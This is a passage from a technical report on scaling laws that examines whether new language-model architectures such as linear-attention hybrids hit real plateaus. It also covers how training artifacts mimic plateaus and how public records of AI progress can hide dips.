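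Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them behaved differently there. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean scaling law in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the study whose models covered a wide range of losses. MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, improved in both, but along curves of different shape. The studies used different architectures, different question wording and, for CommonsenseQA, different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues can't say which difference mattered, so these results don't show that architecture changes the relationship between loss and accuracy. The other differences between the studies could be responsible.

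### MiniMax and Kimi

The best-known suspected case of architectures having the same loss but different abilities involves attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. In *full attention*, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Linear attention* avoids most of that computation by compressing the earlier text into a running memory of fixed size. *Sliding-window attention* avoids it by comparing each token only with nearby earlier ones. Hybrids, such as Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, use full attention in some layers and linear or sliding-window attention in the others.

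The Chinese company MiniMax built MiniMax-Text-01 as a hybrid of linear and full attention, then went back to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Small hybrids had matched full attention on the leading benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at *multi-hop reasoning*, which means connecting several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax designed new small-scale tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun could not tell whether those tests would still predict performance at the next scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses nobody had tested for.

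MiniMax also tried converting M2 into a sliding-window hybrid, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives numbers comparing the hybrid with full attention after pretraining.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
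| Translating a rare language with reference material supplied (MTOB, into English) | 60.0 | 45.0 |

After further training on example tasks, the full-attention model scored 54.7 at repairing software and the hybrid scored 50.2. On a simulated telecom help desk, they scored 32.5 and 21.0. The hybrid did better on a similar retail test, scoring 67.5 to the full-attention model's 62.3. MiniMax judged that the differences on shorter texts were small and mixed, but that full attention was significantly better beyond 32,000 tokens.

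A forecaster who used MMLU and MATH to compare these designs would have called them equal. But the experiment is weaker evidence about architecture than the table suggests, because the hybrid started as a full-attention model. According to Sun, some of the attention patterns that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. A hybrid trained from scratch might have formed these patterns in its full-attention layers. The experiment also compared benchmark scores without matching the models on loss. Sun's reasons for choosing full attention were partly practical, such as the less mature software for linear attention.

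Moonshot, another Chinese company, got a different result the same month with a hybrid trained from the start. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined a new form of linear attention with layers of full attention in a mixture of experts with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. When they trained this hybrid and a full-attention version with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the full-attention model scored 47.2. A hybrid with an older kind of linear attention scored 47.9. On a set of retrieval tests with 128,000 tokens, where MiniMax's hybrid had done badly, Kimi Linear scored highest of the designs compared.

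A hybrid's abilities seem to depend heavily on the details of its design. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention alone did about as well as full attention on most tasks but worse at retrieval. Hybrids matched or beat full attention at retrieval and had lower loss at every budget. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a hybrid with a sliding window of only 128 tokens beat full attention on difficult reasoning tests. The same hybrid did noticeably worse on general benchmarks without an attention sink, a small addition that lets a layer give little weight to all the tokens in view. Sun says that missing sinks don't explain MiniMax's failure.

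Developers have since invested more in attention methods that need less compute. Kimi (2026) announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses the linear attention from Kimi Linear. Its published configuration has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 global ones, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that MiniMax itself was preparing to use sparse attention, which looks up only selected earlier tokens, in its M3 model. K3 makes it hard to argue that hybrids stop working at large scale. But it can't show that hybrids have the same abilities as full-attention models at the same loss, because nobody has published a full-attention model of that size trained in the same way.

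### Equal loss, different long-context ability

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared loss with long-context ability directly. They trained a full-attention transformer and six hybrids, three with sliding windows and three with a running memory. Every second layer in the hybrids kept full attention. The main runs used models with 15 to 104 million non-embedding parameters and 100 to 1,000 training tokens per parameter. For each design, they fitted one scaling law to ordinary loss and another to LongPPL, a measure related to loss that closely tracks performance on long-context benchmarks.

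The seven curves for ordinary loss nearly coincided, but the curves for long-context ability were far apart when training was short and converged as it got longer. The hybrid with the largest window, 2,048 tokens, was the furthest behind at first.

Qiao's team traced the delay to the full-attention layers. Limiting those layers to about 2,000 tokens in a trained hybrid made long-context performance collapse, while limiting the more efficient layers in the same way made little difference. The full-attention layers therefore do most of the long-range retrieval in every hybrid, which would explain why the designs end up performing equally well. These layers learn long-range retrieval more slowly when a large window already supplies enough nearby text to predict most tokens, because training then does little to reinforce the use of more distant text.

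In these experiments, equal loss didn't mean equal abilities partway through training, but the difference was a temporary dip. That dip could still mislead a forecaster, because the designs differed widely even in the shortest runs, which used 100 tokens per parameter, five times Chinchilla's ratio. Qiao and colleagues used very small models and measured retrieval more than reasoning, so their result doesn't rule out the multi-hop problem that MiniMax saw only at scale.

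Such a problem could last for a theoretical reason. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that a hybrid block with a single full-attention layer can follow a chain of lookups, where each answer gives the next question, only if its capacity grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size. Adding recurrent layers doesn't remove this limit. Real hybrids stack many blocks and can do lookups at several points, so the theorem makes MiniMax's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

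The average loss can easily hide a weakness of this kind. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on connecting distant facts, and a new architecture's loss on those tokens is 2 nats higher than the old one's, meaning it gives the right token about a seventh of the probability the old one did. Its average loss rises by only 0.002 nats. The best current forecasts of loss are off by about 0.01 nats, so they couldn't reveal a rise that small.

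### Predicting accuracy without the average loss

Two recent methods drop the second step as forecasters usually carry it out. The simpler one predicts accuracy directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. (Krajewski was also the lead author of the mixture-of-experts forecast in the previous section.) For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they found that accuracy Q follows

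−log Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

Krajewski's team fitted the direct law to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOPs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Averaged over their benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percent of the true accuracy. Two-step forecasts, which predict loss and then convert it to accuracy, were off by 6.4 percent on the same data with a logistic second step and 6.7 percent with a linear one. The team think that errors in the predicted loss grow during the conversion. They found accuracy so predictable partly because their twelve benchmarks follow smoother trends than many in Lourie's sample, and partly because they left out results within 5 points of chance when fitting the law.

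Every model in the study was a standard transformer trained with one recipe. The team didn't test mixtures of experts, among other things, and warns that the exponents may depend on the recipe. A direct law is also harder to carry over to a new architecture than a two-step one, because its A and α combine how efficiently the design lowers loss with how loss turns into accuracy. Replacing C with M·C, where M is the new design's compute multiplier, would work only if M were the same for every benchmark as for loss, and the attention results cast doubt on that assumption.

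The other method trains a neural network, called NeuNeu, to make the forecast. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give NeuNeu a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities that model assigned to each of 256,000 tokens of text, and NeuNeu predicts the model's accuracy later in the run. They trained it on public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20 percent of new runs, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.04 percentage points, compared with 3.29 for logistic curves, which had the advantage of using the true future loss. NeuNeu also identified the better of two runs 76 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the logistic method.

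In a comparison directly relevant to the two-step forecast, they trained one version of the network on past accuracies alone and another that also received the average probability of the tokens. Adding the average made the predictions worse on eight of the ten benchmarks they list, while adding the full set of token probabilities usually helped. If that is also true across architectures, the distribution of losses over tokens might reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in the average.

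Hu's team tested the network on Pythia, a family of models not used in its training, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They describe this as a change of architecture, data and size together, and the logistic curves did especially badly on it. But Pythia models are transformers, as are the models the network was trained on, so neither method has been tested on a design as different as Mamba or a linear-attention hybrid. NeuNeu also needs the first fifth of a run to predict the rest, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks.

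A harder test would be to fit each method to transformers alone and then predict the accuracy of Mamba models. Mayilvahanan's team already has hundreds of Mamba checkpoints. The tasks should include long documents and multi-hop questions, since the short benchmarks in these studies would not have revealed the problem MiniMax reported.

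## How can training runs show whether a plateau is real or temporary?

Performance can stop improving with model size because the architecture has reached its limit, or because of a bad learning rate, an unfinished run, too little training text or a test that has become too easy. Researchers have to rule out each of the other causes, using a different measurement for each, before they can attribute the plateau to the architecture.

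### Instability and badly scaled learning rates

Xiao observed a false limit when training 13 transformers with widths from 128 to 6,144. All had six layers and were trained for 200,000 steps at the same learning rate. Loss fell smoothly with compute up to about 10^20 FLOPs, where the 3,072-wide model's loss was well above the trend. Someone who looked only at final losses might have concluded that transformers had begun to scale badly.

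That model's training curve suggested a different cause. Its loss spiked between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then recovered, which is typical of *training instability*. In a transformer, instability often starts when the scores that attention uses to compare tokens grow too large. After Xiao added QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors used to compute those scores, the spikes disappeared and the scaling curve became smooth again.

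The repaired curve looked like an ordinary scaling law, but another fault remained. Wider models need a lower learning rate, and *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why in detail. The Adam optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. A neuron with D inputs adds up D of these changes, which tend to push in the same direction, so its output moves about D times as far as a single change would move it. The learning rate has to shrink as 1/D to keep that movement constant.

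Xiao's fixed rate was the one the 1/D rule gives for a width of 1,024, so wider models trained at that rate lost ground to the series that followed the rule. QK-Norm did not close the gap, which only the comparison between the two series revealed. Following the rule also reduced the instability without QK-Norm, so QK-Norm had partly treated a symptom. Xiao leaves open whether the rule is also only a partial cure.

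Training can also be smooth when the learning rate is too high. In Xiao's other experiments, the best rate was far below the highest one at which training stayed stable. Models trained near that upper limit had smooth loss curves but finished with a higher loss than those trained at the best rate.

### Comparing whole loss curves

The direct test is to search for the best learning rate again at the sizes where the curve bends, but this is often too expensive. A cheaper check uses the entire course of training instead of only the final loss. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each model's loss curve as

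ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

where x is the fraction of the run completed, L(x) is the loss at that point and E is the fitted loss floor. In compute-optimal series with well-chosen settings, the curves for different model sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another. They call this *scaling collapse*.

The two-variable scaling law explains it. In compute-optimal training, the model-size term and the data term keep the same ratio at every size. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curve is then

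ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1), with r = α/β

and model size has dropped out. If α and β are both 1/3, every model's reducible loss should be about 13 percent above its final value halfway through the run, whether the model has 10 million parameters or 10 billion.

When Qiu and colleagues gave simple networks of different widths the same learning rate, the loss curves no longer matched. The mismatch appeared even among small networks, whose final losses were almost the same as when the learning rate was scaled correctly with width. Xiao had needed larger models to see this kind of fault. In a separate test on transformers, the curves also stopped matching when the training data grew too fast with model size, although this barely worsened the scaling law.

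Those transformers had only 10 to 80 million parameters. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same behaviour in language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, provided the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and the optimizer's effective memory stayed the same across sizes. *Abra* (2026) reports the same behaviour in image-generating diffusion models, whose rescaled curves differed by no more than random noise after the first 15 percent of training.

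Bergsma's team, at the chip company Cerebras, used the match to diagnose a failure in training a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The loss didn't visibly rise until after 90 percent of training, but it had started to drift from the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model at about 60 percent, when the job restarted on a new allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss, which occurred only with certain batch sizes. The late rise alone might have suggested repetitive text instead. After the team fixed the code and restarted from before the drift, the loss closely followed the expected curve.

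Matching curves do not rule out a plateau, because the rescaling subtracts the floor fitted to that series of models. An architecture with a high floor could therefore produce a perfect match. Qiu and colleagues show that the curves can match only if the best reducible loss follows a power law in compute, so if an architecture's scaling law really did bend, its curves would separate even with ideal settings. A mismatch is a reason to retune, and the bend is evidence about the architecture only if it remains after retuning.

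### Runs that have not finished

The learning rate also changes within a run, so the loss partway through can be a poor guide to the final result. In a *warmup-stable-decay* schedule, the rate climbs, stays high for most of the run and drops quickly near the end. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) report that loss improves slowly during the long middle phase and stays above that of a run whose rate falls gradually. When the rate drops, the loss falls sharply, often ending lower than in the gradual run.

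"Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates: A River Valley Loss Landscape Perspective" compares the loss to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A high learning rate makes the model bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss up, but it also moves the model quickly downstream. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing, so the loss drops and shows how much progress the model has made. Suppose a model's loss is 2.60 nats in mid-run, of which 0.10 comes from bouncing, while a second model, whose rate is already low, has a loss of 2.54. The first model looks worse, but its loss would fall to about 2.50 if its rate were lowered too.

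The valley is a conjecture about how the loss behaves, but Wen and colleagues found some direct support for it. They blended the parameters of two saved copies of a model from the high-rate phase in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss dipped and then rose between the two copies, as it would across a valley. When they blended two copies from the decay phase, the loss fell steadily from one copy to the other.

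To test whether such a run has stalled, researchers can train a copy of the model for a short time while lowering the learning rate, then measure the loss. This decay takes only about a tenth of the training. Repeating it at several points gives several measurements from one run, and if those also stop improving, the high learning rate did not cause the plateau. Wen's team continued the main run from each decayed copy, returning to the high rate. With models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, measured after 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, the results were about as good as those of separate runs with a schedule tuned to each length.

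Unfinished runs can also give the wrong ranking. When Bergsma and colleagues compared weight-decay settings for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss partway through training was not reliably the best. They chose much better settings by aligning each partial loss curve with a rescaled curve predicted from small models and estimating the final loss from that. This method found a setting almost as good as the best one after 30 percent of training, and it needed only 10 percent for a model with 3.3 billion parameters.

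A long flat stretch in the loss curve may be normal. Bergsma's team found that when a model is trained on more tokens per parameter, its loss drops earlier and then stays nearly level for longer.

### Repeated text

A model can also stall because it has run out of new text. As it repeats the same documents, it increasingly memorizes them. Loss on the training text keeps falling, while loss on held-out text falls more slowly, levels off or rises, so researchers have to track both.

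Xiao shows that when a small image network trained repeatedly on a limited set of pictures, a gap soon opened between its error on those pictures and its error on new ones. Language models trained on plentiful web text showed no such gap, even after a 250,000-fold increase in compute. Xiao warns that the gap could appear in language models too if compute keeps growing faster than the supply of good text.

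Bergsma's longest runs, with 234 tokens per parameter, may show early overfitting. Late in training, the larger models' training loss fell more than expected while their loss on held-out text stayed on the predicted curve, so anyone who watched only the training loss would have overestimated the progress.

The deciding test is to train the same model for the same number of steps on more distinct text. If the held-out loss improves, a shortage of text caused the plateau. When no more text is available, researchers can try stronger regularization, which helped Xu's models on repeated text. If that fails, the plateau may be real for that amount of text, meaning that more compute alone would not lower the loss.

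When training data is limited, a model's error on new examples can rise as the model becomes just big enough to fit its training set perfectly, then fall again as it grows further. Researchers call this *double descent*. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyses examples from transformers trained to translate. An experimenter who stopped while the error was rising would conclude that scaling had begun to hurt, and could correct the mistake only by using larger models or a bigger dataset.

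### Task scores that stall

Task scores can stay flat while a model is still changing. Wu and Lo (2025) studied this in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, using 56 language models and six multiple-choice tasks. On such tasks, accuracy barely changes over a wide range of compute and then rises sharply.

Accuracy records only whether the model picked the right answer. Wu and Lo instead scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option, after rescaling the probabilities of all the options to add up to 1. Scores range from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). They then sorted the questions by how well the models below the take-off point had scored on them, and divided them into groups of equal size, using ten groups for MMLU's 14,042 questions.

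On the hardest questions, scores got worse with scale before they improved. On the easiest ones, they improved, got worse and then improved steadily. The early trends roughly cancelled out. For example, a model might start by guessing among four options, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.25, and then move to 0.40 on the easy half of a test and 0.13 on the hard half. Its average score would change only from −0.563 to −0.558, even though its answers had changed a great deal.

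To answer one of the hard MMLU questions, a model must pick the direction in which heat *doesn't* flow. The smaller models assigned an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the negation, and only 0.18 to the right answer. A somewhat better model that still doesn't account for the negation will give this wrong answer a higher probability. Wu and Lo suggest that double descent explains the temporary decline on easy questions. This is less convincing, because double descent happens when models can fit their training data perfectly, and most language models are far from doing so.

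The sorting also produces part of the pattern. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the smaller models' scores, so the hardest group necessarily contains the questions on which those models were most confidently wrong. Grouping the questions is still useful because it can show changes in scores that an average hides.

Wu and Lo also used the groups to make forecasts. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, extended both, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. They report that this method, using only models from before the take-off, captured the later rise on MMLU, arithmetic and a set of questions in Persian. But they identified the take-off point by eye and used data right up to it, so the test does not show how far in advance the method works.

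Scores also flatten at the top of the scale. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 4 percent of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 96 percent. Small differences near such a ceiling are also hard to detect. On a 500-question test, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent has a standard error of about 1 point, so the test can't reliably distinguish that model from one with a true accuracy of 96 percent.

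A harder version of the same task shows whether a ceiling caused the stall. For example, MiniMax's full-attention model and its hybrid tied at finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens, but their scores differed widely at 128,000. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can also help, because it may keep rising after accuracy has stopped.

### What would count as a real plateau

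Even after ruling out all these causes, researchers can't identify a plateau by comparing two architectures at a single compute budget. In a hypothetical example, two designs are trained with the same compute. The established design has a reducible loss of 1.00 nat and an exponent of 0.178, and the suspect design's loss is 0.05 nats higher. The table gives three possible explanations and what each predicts at larger budgets. Each cell shows the loss gap, followed by the suspect design's compute multiplier, which is below 1 when that design is less efficient.

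| How the suspect design differs | At the tested budget | At 100 times the budget | At 10,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 5 percent higher | 0.050 nats; 0.76 | 0.022 nats; 0.76 | 0.010 nats; 0.76 |
| Coefficient 5 percent higher and exponent of 0.168 | 0.050 nats; 0.76 | 0.044 nats; 0.59 | 0.029 nats; 0.45 |
| Loss floor 0.05 nats higher | 0.050 nats; 0.76 | 0.050 nats; 0.55 | 0.050 nats; 0.28 |

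The three explanations look identical at the tested budget. Only a higher floor would mean that the suspect design plateaus at a loss the established design can beat. With a smaller exponent, the suspect design keeps improving but becomes less and less competitive. A falling multiplier is therefore a warning sign of a plateau, not proof of one. Even at 100 times the tested budget, the gaps for the smaller exponent and the higher floor differ by only 0.006 nats, less than the typical error of about 0.01 nats in the best current forecasts.

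A multiplier can also fall because one of the two methods being compared is tuned less well at larger scales. The clearest evidence comes from an optimizer study by Qiu and colleagues, which cites an earlier comparison where Muon's multiplier over AdamW shrank from 1.4 to 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the learning rate and weight decay properly, the multiplier stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly disappeared with incorrect scaling. Small errors matter because, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40 percent in the estimated compute.

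The optimizer results still conflict. Ferbach and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank with scale, even though they tuned the learning rate for each optimizer. But they searched for the best learning rate directly only in models of up to 664 million parameters, and used a fitted rule for their two largest models. Their own optimizer's advantage over AdamW also shrank with scale at one value of a setting that controls the influence of past gradients, but grew at a slightly higher value. An architecture's multiplier could be equally sensitive to one badly chosen setting.

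A convincing case for a plateau would need all of the following:

1. Researchers train both architectures at several budgets that span several factors of ten.
2. They tune each architecture separately at every budget, and search widely enough that the best settings don't lie at the edge of the range.
3. They finish every run, including the learning-rate decay, and measure loss on the same held-out text.
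4. The suspect architecture's compute multiplier keeps falling as compute grows, and further tuning doesn't restore it.
5. The suspect architecture's fitted floor is higher than its rival's, and the uncertainty interval for the difference excludes zero.

The poor scaling of Performer, for example, fails the second condition, because Tay's team used essentially one training recipe for every design.

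The last condition is the hardest to meet. Raising both the floor and the exponent in a fit can leave the curve nearly unchanged, as happened when Besiroglu's team refitted Hoffmann's data, so comparing the best estimates of the two floors is not enough. Researchers can resample the training runs many times, refit both laws each time and record the difference between the floors. If 95 percent of those differences lie in a range entirely above zero, equal floors are unlikely. These fits must let each floor vary separately. Ferbach's team gave all their optimizers one shared floor, which is reasonable for optimizers but would hide the plateau in a test of architectures.

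If the rival's measured loss falls below the suspect architecture's floor on the same text, that floor can't be the entropy of the text. This test doesn't require estimating the rival's floor, but in the invented example it would take about 20 million times the tested budget. It is therefore practical only when the floors are far apart or the models are already close to them.

Even a case for a real plateau that met all five conditions would depend on the settings researchers had tried. Xiao points out that any scaling law describes one way of adjusting width, depth, data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay together, and that a better way may exist. Kaplan's split between model size and data seemed sound until Hoffmann's team found a better one. Experiments can't prove that no retuning will remove a plateau, but each serious attempt that fails strengthens the case that the plateau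 is real.

### Why a fitted curve cannot foresee a bend

A forecaster looking at a flat stretch would like to know whether it will end. An ordinary scaling law can't help, because it has only one exponent. Caballero's team proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is the loss or another measure of error, and x is compute, data or model size. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the first stretch and c₀ sets its slope. Each bend i adds three constants: its location dᵢ, the change in slope cᵢ, and fᵢ, which sets how gradual the bend is. A temporary plateau is a stretch with a slope near zero, followed by a bend that makes the curve steeper. With enough bends, the formula can fit any smooth curve.

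The formula also extrapolates well. On a set of image-recognition tasks, it gave the best predictions of five formulas in 69 percent of cases, against 14 percent for the next best. On language tasks, it was best in 75 percent of cases, against 10 percent for the next best. But the points used for fitting generally covered the area around a bend, so the formula was extending a curve that had already bent.

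Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of such forecasts on a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Even after averaging more than a thousand runs at each dataset size, they could predict the later curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation without noise, they needed points up to 415, almost exactly where the bend was.

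The formula shows why. If a bend that changes the slope by 0.1 is gradual (f = 1), it has already shifted the curve by about 1 percent at a tenth of the bend's location and by 4 percent at half of it. If the bend is sharp (f = 0.1), the shift at the halfway point is about 0.001 percent, which is too small to measure in a model's loss.

Fitting a bend takes a lot of data, even when the bend is visible. A curve with one bend has six constants, but the ArchSpace protocol, for example, produces best losses at only five budgets. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes that most existing methods give a single best estimate. A range of possible curves would be more informative, but its width beyond the data would depend on which bends the forecaster assumed were likely.

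A flat stretch therefore can't show by itself whether a sharp improvement lies ahead, and a steady decline can't rule out a later plateau. Conclusions about whether improvement has stopped are safe only for the budgets tested and perhaps a little beyond. Within that range, the measurements in the table can show whether a flat stretch is a real plateau or has another cause.

| Cause | How it looks | Deciding measurement |
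|---|---|---|
| Training instability | Final loss jumps above the trend at some size, with spikes during the run | Repeat the run with a stabilizing step such as QK-Norm, or with a lower learning rate |
| Learning rate scaled wrongly with size | Smooth runs whose final losses gradually fall behind | Search learning rates again at the largest sizes; compare rescaled loss curves |
| Software or numerical fault | One run drifts away from the rescaled curve of smaller models | Restart from before the drift with the fault fixed |
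| Learning rate still high | Loss is nearly flat in mid-run | Lower the learning rate on a saved copy and measure its final loss |
| Repeated text | Training loss falls while held-out loss stalls or rises | Train on more distinct text, or with stronger regularization |
| Double descent | Error rises with model size, then falls | Train larger models or enlarge the dataset |
| Opposite trends on easy and hard questions | Overall score stays flat, often near chance | Score the probability of the right answer, grouped by difficulty |
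| Benchmark ceiling | Score stays flat near the maximum | Use a harder version of the task |
| Smaller exponent | Loss keeps falling, but more slowly than the rival's | Multiplier falls with compute after separate tuning, with no evidence of unequal floors |
| Real plateau of the architecture | Loss levels off above the rival's | Multiplier falls with compute after separate tuning, and the interval for the difference in floors excludes zero |

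## Can a plateau be recognised in the public record of AI progress?

People outside the AI companies can't run most of these tests. They see when a model comes out and how it scores, so they judge progress by plotting the best scores by release date. When the plot goes flat, they want to know whether AI has reached a limit or developers are moving from one approach to another.

### Why a dip and a plateau look alike

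Charts of AI progress usually show a *running maximum*, the highest score that any model has reached by each date. It can rise or stay level, but it can't fall. Epoch AI, a research institute, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, both publish widely used charts of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), both have by default plotted only the models that beat every earlier one at release. These charts therefore omit disappointing models, and a bad year appears only as a wider gap between two points.

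Companies also choose what to release, and they have little reason to sell a new design that does worse than their current product. Suppose the best public model scores 100 on some index. Its developer may have run out of ways to improve it, or may have switched to a new architecture that scores 80 in its first test and gains 4 points a month. Either way, the public record stays at 100 for the next five months. If the developer did switch, it releases the new design in the sixth month, at 104, and never publishes the lower scores.

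Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it neared its limits and the next replaced it. This record, too, includes only the best results, so it doesn't show how slow the first prototypes of each generation were.

Release dates give a rough idea of how long a flat stretch must last to be unusual. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, list the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, up to November 2025. Ten of them came out between May 2024 and November 2025, on average two months apart, and the longest gap was 104 days. If new records kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of waiting six months or more for the next one would be about 5 percent. A gap that long would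 suggest something had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the change was permanent. The list includes an earlier, longer gap of nearly eight months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

Measurement error can also hide a real plateau. Suppose companies release ten equally capable models one after another, and each model's score contains a random error. The first score is right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average too high by 1.5 standard deviations of the error. The record score therefore tends to rise even though the models are no better.

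The public record also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump, at its Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. With the internal models included, progress since October 2025 looks about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

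### The pre-training plateau of 2024 and 2025

The best-known claims of a plateau concerned *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, thought the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

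GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and some observers were disappointed again. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. By August, several companies had finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but none had produced a very large jump in capability.

But METR's record of the best models showed no flat stretch. New models set records in September, October and December 2024, just as reports of a plateau were appearing and people were debating whether pre-training had stalled. Progress on METR's tasks was also speeding up. Greenblatt calculated that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

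The most prominent recovery from an apparent plateau in AI progress came mainly from reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Developers trained these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before answering. This changed the training method rather than the architecture, so the recovery is little evidence about whether scaling-law forecasts hold when architectures change.

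Two years later, OpenAI published data on pre-training itself in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of several models on one set of held-out data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and had fallen below 0.8 by November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the accompanying graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, started solving open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year.

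On this evidence, the stall was real but temporary. It's less clear that scaling had failed. Loss was flat across the other models of those years, but GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a loss that Mowshowitz puts close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. More scale therefore still lowered the loss in early 2025. Because the graph plots loss against release date rather than compute, we can't tell from it whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as a scaling law would have predicted, or how far the other models were flat because OpenAI put its compute elsewhere.

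The same data contain a dip that did not show in the public record. If Mowshowitz has read the graph correctly, OpenAI's pre-training loss was worse for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4.5. Charts of overall ability kept rising because reasoning more than made up for the worse loss. Reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss, which OpenAI itself lists as a weakness of the measure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*.

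The loss figures have other problems. The test set is small and comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures mostly measure how well a model predicts that company's code. OpenAI also switched to a different tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the comparison between GPT-4 and later models and the length of the stall are both unreliable. The fall from GPT-5.3 onward is more reliable if the tokenizer stayed the same. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

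OpenAI attributes the renewed fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to the automation of research, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. "Research" could mean new architectures, better optimizers, better data or all of them, so the explanation doesn't show whether architecture played a part.

### What developers disclose about their architectures

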